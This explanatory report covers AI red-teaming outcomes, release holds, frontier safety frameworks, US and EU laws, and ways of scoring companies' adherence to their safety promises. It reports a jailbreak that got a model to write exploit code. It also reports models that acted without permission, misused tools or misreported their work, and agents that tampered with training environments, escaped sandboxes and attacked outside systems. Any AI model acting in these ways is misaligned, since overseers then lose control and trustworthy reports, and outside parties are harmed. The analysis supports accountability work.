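In June 2026 the US government forced a model off the market over a finding that its developer considered minor. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and, on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality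 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

Pre-release testing hadn't simply failed. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model can be made completely resistant to jailbreaks. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were likely harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. The company also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

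This is good evidence that the "capability gain" on Anthropic's scale was low, meaning that the reported examples gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether someone could develop the technique into something worse. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in a low rating, and this account comes from Anthropic itself. CAISI did test the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong".

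Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though a new attack on the same weakness might succeed more often. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been unavailable for nearly three weeks because the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

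### GPT-6.1 Astra and other releases held back

The clearest public case of safety tests stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it did so because, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had and hadn't done.

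The new version had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat this kind of behavioural fault as a reason to block a launch, and here it did so.

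OpenAI probably gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than it seems. It could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. It also kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. And it had just disclosed another incident in training, so launching a model with known problems of the same sort would have been hard to defend. OpenAI did hold the model back, but that doesn't show it would do so as readily if a rival had overtaken it and it had nothing else to sell.

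OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds uncomfortably close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, though it may have been much milder in the new model. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the threshold OpenAI applied, to judge whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or OpenAI lowered the standard.

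A company may also delay a release to finish testing, even before it has found a specific problem. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, in The Hans India, reports that the chief executive said the company needed more time for safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model the following month. It could not have rolled this model back in 24 hours, as it did with GPT-4o, so there is good reason to demand stronger evidence before releasing an open model than before updating a hosted one.

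### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Counting the failures and successes above would not show how often red-teaming fails, because successes are less likely to become public. The public hears about most failures because users run into them, but when a tester finds a fault and an engineer fixes it, the public usually finds out only if the company chooses to announce it.

Suppose a company's models develop 100 serious faults in a year. Staff catch and fix 95, and five reach the public. Four of those five make the news, and the company announces one of the 95 it fixed. Anyone counting public cases would find four failures out of five, or 80%, although only 5% of the faults reached the public. Suppose another company has only ten serious faults and catches five, and it also ends up with four failures in the news and one announced success. Its public record would be the same as the first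 company's, although 50% of its faults reached the public.

The bias can also run in the other direction, because some failures stay hidden. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into outside systems, so anyone counting failures in the spring of 2026 would have missed it. It is also unclear what to count. The GPT-4o update was one failed launch, but it included at least two missed warnings. Claude Opus 4 was a success if we count releases, but an incomplete retest if we count findings.

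A company could calculate a useful rate from its own records. It would need a log of every serious finding, showing the first severity rating and any later change, the fix, the snapshot on which someone retested it, and who accepted the remaining risk. It would also have to add the faults that came to light only after release and check whether a tester had reported each one.

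## What companies have promised about testing, and what the law requires

Frontier AI companies have been making public promises about testing since July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised "internal and external red-teaming" for risks including weapons, hacking, bias and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to draw on "independent domain experts" for every major release, publish "the results of adversarial testing" and reward outsiders who reported faults.

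None of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model. A company could red-team a model, publish alarming results and release it the same day without breaking any of them. The commitments also cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose new model merely matched a rival's best could argue that they didn't apply. They probably also exclude updates to existing models, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

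At the Bletchley summit later that year, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The next set of promises did include conditions for stopping. Sixteen companies initially agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The commitments list internal and external red-teaming among good practices. Companies choose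 their own thresholds, decide when outside evaluations are appropriate, and may withhold information that is dangerous or commercially sensitive.

### What the frameworks and the Accord add

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set them for halting development. Only seven promised thorough elicitation, which is a serious gap because the policies depend on noticing when a model reaches a threshold.

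OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises automated capability tests before every release it covers. Expert red-teaming is one of several "deep dives" that the Safety Advisory Group can request for more evidence. Outside evaluators take part if they are available and OpenAI thinks the release warrants it. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarize them. It also promises not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

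Governments have arranged some outside testing through voluntary agreements with developers. The consultancy EY reports that several developers agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to their models before release, and that an executive order then made pre-release review a formal option.

The most recent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text, reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an "independent external auditor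 or evaluator" checks the monitoring again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by covering training, which is when OpenAI's agents first learned to tamper with their environments. But none of its four layers mentions red-teaming, so an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring was "operating as intended" even if no one had tested the model by attacking it.

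The companies also don't have to publish the audits. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document has no penalties, doesn't define independence and doesn't specify what the directors must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the document, called it a significant positive step.

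On 3 December, the signatories met administration officials and agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### Which promises anyone can check

The wording of a promise determines how easily an outsider can tell whether a company kept it.

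| Kind of wording | Example | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A dated act | Accord signatories will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026" | Whether the company had hired one by that date |
| A threshold with a consequence | OpenAI will "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Whether the model reached the level, when OpenAI specified the safeguards, and what work continued before then |
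| A judgement left to the company | OpenAI will arrange outside attacks on safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them | How the company reached its decision |
| An aspiration | "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", from 2023 | Nothing definite |

The Accord's signatories also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. That wording weakens the deadline, because a company could miss it and still say it had aimed to meet it. The signatories firmly promise to hire an auditor, but they don't specify how much the auditor will see.

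Whether a model has reached a threshold depends partly on the company's own judgment. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, but its final decision also rests on "holistic judgment". In its framework, as quoted by METR, Meta promises to stop development if a model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold and cannot be mitigated", but Meta makes both assessments itself. xAI's framework is weaker still, because it lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

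Companies have some legitimate reasons for flexible wording. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because understanding of frontier risks is still developing. A company that tied its decision to one benchmark could find a year later that every model passed it, or that models had learned to cheat on it. But with flexible wording, outsiders can't check the decision by comparing a score with a fixed threshold, so it is more important for the company to publish its reasons.

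Another weak verb is "expect". In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update" the framework before it had one. This wasn't a promise, so OpenAI could fail to do it without breaking its word. The company was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement linked to the April 2025 version. The announcement did set out safeguards for Critical capabilities, but it came more than three weeks after OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that level.

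### How OpenAI rewrote its rules in 2025

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that the April 2025 revision would focus more sharply on particular risks and set stronger requirements for minimizing them. OpenAI also wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. The new version tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

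"Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit this definition and removed it from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and that it would deal with the rest through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

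In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The first version of the framework had set the Critical level for persuasion at a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm by OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a "Research Category", its label for dangers that need more study, as it did with nuclear risks.

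Another critic thought OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were pointing in the right direction but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). This is a reasonable objection to the central promise, because a company can't show that it has "sufficiently" minimized a risk unless someone has settled how low the risk must be.

The revision also includes a clause on rivals' conduct. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

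- OpenAI judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI argues that a dangerous model elsewhere raises the risk to everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival, safeguards that greatly burden legitimate users by blocking harmless requests may protect hardly anyone. Under the second condition, the public would at least learn what had happened.

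The clause is weak because it lets the least careful capable developer set the minimum level of safeguards. If one company released a dangerous model with almost no protection, two careful companies with this clause could each lower their safeguards to slightly above that company's and conclude that their own change made little difference. Criminals could then use any of three poorly protected models. The clause also assumes that OpenAI can measure a rival's safeguards accurately, which is difficult even for testers who work with the developer.

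### Anthropic's pause pledge and Google DeepMind's additions

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The new version dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports about the company's models.

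Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the less careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument has some force, particularly for a company that is level with its rivals or behind them. But a company is also most tempted to skip a safeguard when it faces competition, so the pledge now lapses when it is most needed. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has a significant lead, because that depends partly on models its rivals haven't released.

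Google DeepMind has expanded its framework in some respects. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. It also sets capability levels for misalignment, as well as for misuse and for automating AI research.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". In December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks. Both findings can be right, because METR recorded whether a framework had such a condition, while the reviewers judged whether it had become weaker. Anthropic also changed its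 policy after METR's count. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, but readers can check the reviewers' claim by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

### Why a weakened promise isn't a broken one

A company breaks a promise when it fails to do what its published text required at the time, and weakens one when it changes the text in a way that lets it do less and still comply. For example, Anthropic would have broken its policy if it had kept developing a model in January 2026 after meeting the policy's conditions for a pause. The same decision in March might have fully complied with version 3.0 of the policy.

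A company can therefore follow its policy perfectly while revisions to that policy steadily weaken protection. A company with demanding rules might also break one occasionally and still be more careful than a company that never promised anything. Adherence has to be judged against the version in force on the day of the decision, but seeing how protection has changed requires comparing versions.

Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks. All 12 frameworks that METR examined allow for updates, and rules written in 2023 would be poor guides to agents that work unsupervised for days. A company that relaxes a rule months before it applies to any model, and publishes evidence that the rule was mistaken, has a much better case than one that relaxes it in the week the rule would have delayed a launch.

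### California and the duty to follow one's own rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made some of these promises enforceable since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

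The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under the strictest duties, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine.

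SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment, and then follow its own description. It doesn't specify how much red-teaming to do or require outside testers. A company that promises 1,000 hours of expert testing and does 100 has a legal problem, but if it promises only to test as it considers appropriate, almost any amount will comply. Making promises binding might therefore lead cautious lawyers to recommend vaguer ones.

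Under the law, a company that ignores its framework can face a penalty, but a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Companies can still weaken their rules, but it is harder to do so without the public knowing.

OpenAI now has two overlapping frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under California's SB 53. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said the Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". A practice that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore probably harder to enforce under SB 53, though a false public statement about it could still get OpenAI into trouble.

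The legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has a wider scope than OpenAI's own framework in at least two ways. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier. It probably includes manipulation because the EU's code lists it among the risks that companies must assess.

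### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. These developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, according to the text quoted by METR. The code also generally expects independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

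The public may not see everything the regulator sees. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, is a public summary of a fuller safety framework under the code.

| Law | Main duties related to testing | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report on new models | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk, including documented adversarial testing | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
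| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European fine is the only one in the table whose maximum rises with the company's turnover. For a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025.

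New York's law largely follows California's but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. Audits could make the judgement clauses more useful, because an auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether it had seriously considered outside testing or never discussed it.

Compliance with these laws doesn't establish that a model is safe. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the EU code, with some material from California's law. METR warned that the framework might not comply fully with either, and said it didn't believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

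Voluntary promises may have some legal force too. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that publicly sign the Accord and then break it. It would be much easier to show that a company had deceived people if it broke a promise with a deadline, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December, than if it failed to make its internal controls "robust".

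The companies said they intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Laws are now in force in California and the EU, so a company could argue that the commitments have lapsed. A critic could answer that neither law covers everything on the 2023 list, and that California's doesn't require red-teaming at all.

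## Measuring whether companies keep their promises

Anyone checking whether a company kept a promise first needs the exact text that applied to that company, which can differ even between companies that appear to have signed the same document. The White House commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the limit to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A new model could therefore be covered by the September text but not the July one.

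### From a promise to a score

Once researchers have the text, they split it into yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A promise of "internal and external red-teaming" needs at least two, because a company might do only internal red-teaming. Wang and colleagues added a third on whether the testing covered the risks listed in the commitment. They copied each indicator's wording from the commitments to avoid scoring companies on promises they hadn't made.

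The researchers must then decide what evidence is enough for a yes. Under a lenient rule, a company's written statement that it red-teams its models might be enough. A stricter rule might require the model version, the dates of the test and a description of what the testers attempted. The researchers must also set a cutoff date and decide whether to accept press reports. If they settle these questions after seeing the evidence, they can easily end up with a rule that favours a company they already trust.

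Researchers next search system cards, safety frameworks, blog posts and research papers. They should save a dated copy of everything they rely on, because companies replace and delete web pages.

Two people then code the indicators separately and compare their answers. Simple agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two coders each mark 24 of 30 indicators as met, and they give the same answer on 24 of the 30, or 80%. Coders who said yes that often would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

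kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders agreed rather poorly. Their indicators probably need clearer criteria.

Finally, the researchers send the company its draft scores and invite a reply, because the company may know of a document they missed. If it offers only a private assurance, they can report that it gave one, but readers cannot check it.

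A company's silence can affect its score more than any of this. Suppose a company has met five of ten indicators and broken one, and the researchers can find nothing about the other four. The company scores 50% (5/10) if the researchers count those four as failures, and 83% (5/6) if they leave them out.

Neither number shows that the company's true rate of adherence could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on whether it kept the four promises it hasn't reported on. Leaving silence out of the score also rewards secrecy, because the company would have scored 5/5, or 100%, if it had hidden its one failure. Counting silence as failure gives companies a reason to publish, but it treats a company that kept its word without saying so the same as one that broke it. Researchers can avoid choosing between these methods by reporting all three counts: five met, one broken and four unknown.

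### The White House commitments

In a study published in August 2025, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from the eight White House commitments. The companies were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise, including when it had published nothing relevant. The researchers gathered documents by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more. They used nothing published after 31 December 2024.

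The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, which may partly explain its low score. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The three indicators for this commitment covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, since it has good reason not to explain its defences to potential thieves. Some of the 11 also mostly don't develop their own models. But Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose more without weakening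 security. For instance, a company could confirm that it has an insider threat programme without describing how it works.

The overall score is also a poor guide to red-teaming. Only three of the 30 indicators cover red-teaming, compared with seven for public reporting, so a company could score 90% without any evidence that it had red-teamed a model. And because each answer is yes or no, a brief exercise could earn the same point as six months of expert attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring loses this kind of information.

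The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. This is fair in that each company controls the evidence it is scored on. But it also excludes most of the evidence that could show a company had broken a promise, since companies rarely publish proof of their own failures. For example, the rule would exclude Politico's report that three developers hadn't given the UK's institute early access to their models. A zero therefore usually means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and it doesn't show that the company broke a promise.

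The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything, either. The automated search covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, about half a year before the first seven signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment and what they changed because of it. Such reports would have been a small burden for companies of this size, and would have saved the researchers from searching through hundreds of documents.

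### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on expert judgement. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organized it under 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed the companies about matters they often keep private, such as outside testing and how they treat whistleblowers. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in each area. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

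| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
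| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", the area that covers plans for controlling far more capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+.

Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the seven reviewers' grades counted equally, one reviewer could have raised the score by about 0.04, enough for a C+, by grading OpenAI one step higher throughout. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or a few harsh ones lowered a company's score. The new edition also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which makes changes since the last edition harder to interpret.

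Whether a company answered the survey probably matters here too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the four companies that did not answer got the four lowest scores. They may have lost marks because the reviewers knew less about them, or they may not have answered because they had little to report.

A more basic objection is that the index isn't designed to measure whether companies keep their promises. Its reviewers apply their own standards of good practice, so a company could keep every promise and still fail. For example, the indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organized, and whether it answered the institute's survey, though a company can decline both without breaking a promise.

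One advantage of the index over the White House study is that its reviewers can consider quality. For risk assessment, the institute asks them to judge the tests companies have carried out rather than the tests they have promised. This comes closer to measuring conduct, although the reviewers still learn about most tests from what companies publish or report in the survey. The White House study measures whether companies disclosed evidence of particular actions, so OpenAI's 83% in that study is consistent with its C from the institute. The company had published something relevant on most of the indicators, and a year and a half later the institute's reviewers thought its practices were mediocre.

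### Late and missing system cards

A dated document should be easier to check than a company's whole record, because anyone can see when the company releases a model and when it publishes the system card. Yet three disputes in 2025 still depended on how promises were worded.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. It published a short card about three weeks later, and critics complained that the card contained little about safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments. It had described the March version as experimental and said the model had gone through safety tests before release.

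The White House text called for reports on significant public releases but set no deadline, so a strict coder might mark the promise as kept late rather than broken. Still, Google's "experimental" label is a weak excuse for the delay. Members of the public could use the model, and the label made no difference to anyone trying to misuse it. If a company can postpone its safety report by changing the label on a release, its promise to publish one means little.

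OpenAI has a better defence for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025 without a system card. It said the model didn't need a separate card because it wasn't a frontier model. The July 2023 commitments, which OpenAI signed, covered only models beyond the industry frontier. GPT-4.1 was a strong coding model, but OpenAI already had more capable reasoning models, so OpenAI probably didn't break this promise as written. Critics could still reasonably object that developers were about to build products on a model whose safety results they couldn't read.

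xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card only in August. Researchers at rival companies criticized the omission, while an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so Grok 4 can't have broken them. It did sign the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to be open about how they carry out their promises but don't require a system card on the day of release. A coder would have to mark this as unclear, even though xAI gave the public less information at launch than most of its competitors would have.

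All three companies may have run their tests, and a late card breaks, at most, a promise to disclose. But outsiders can't confirm that the tests took place until they have the results, and users most need to know about a model's faults in the first weeks after its release.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made a more serious allegation, because this time the promise had legal force. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the classification was a precaution. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model at that level and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its published framework, and California's SB 53 had required it to follow that framework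 since 1 January.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to work alone over long periods. Based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

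The disagreement is over what the rule meant and whether the model met the condition that OpenAI read into it. Even if OpenAI read the rule correctly, it could be wrong about the model, since indirect tests can miss an ability. If it misread the rule, the tests of autonomy wouldn't matter.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can hack but can't pursue a goal for long is less likely to do serious damage on its own initiative. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model fell under it. It also explained its interpretation when it released the model the rule might have restrained. Its case would have been much stronger if it had clarified the text a few months earlier. The allegation is unproven, and no court has decided which reading is correct.

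Anyone using indicators should code a promise that can be read two ways twice, once under each reading, and publish both answers. Choosing the company's reading every time would reward vague drafting, and choosing the critic's would turn a disagreement about wording into a finding that the company broke the law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it was the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

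The suit makes two claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, the state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

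The first claim is the one that bears most directly on promises. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with assurances of three kinds:

- It had robust monitoring of its models.
- It tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them.
- It kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

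The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. It also objects that the company deliberately removes protections from experimental models. This objection is weak by itself, since tests of hacking ability often require removing protections.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack supports part of the state's case, since staff had investigated an alert about the package server in June and let the test continue. That is good evidence of poor oversight at the time, but it doesn't establish whether a particular assurance was misleading. That depends on when OpenAI gave the assurance, what it claimed and what the company knew then. For example, an assurance from 2024 could have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it but false by June 2026.

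The two sides also disagree about how foreseeable the attack was. OpenAI called it unprecedented and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, a "warning shot". The state calls it "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Warning that AI might someday carry out attacks is very different from knowing that one's own agents are about to. The alert in June seems much stronger evidence that the attack was foreseeable, because it concerned the same server and the same kind of test.

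### The 80 incidents

The state's suit alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". This number is easy to misread. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint went further, describing at least 80 reported cyber incidents.

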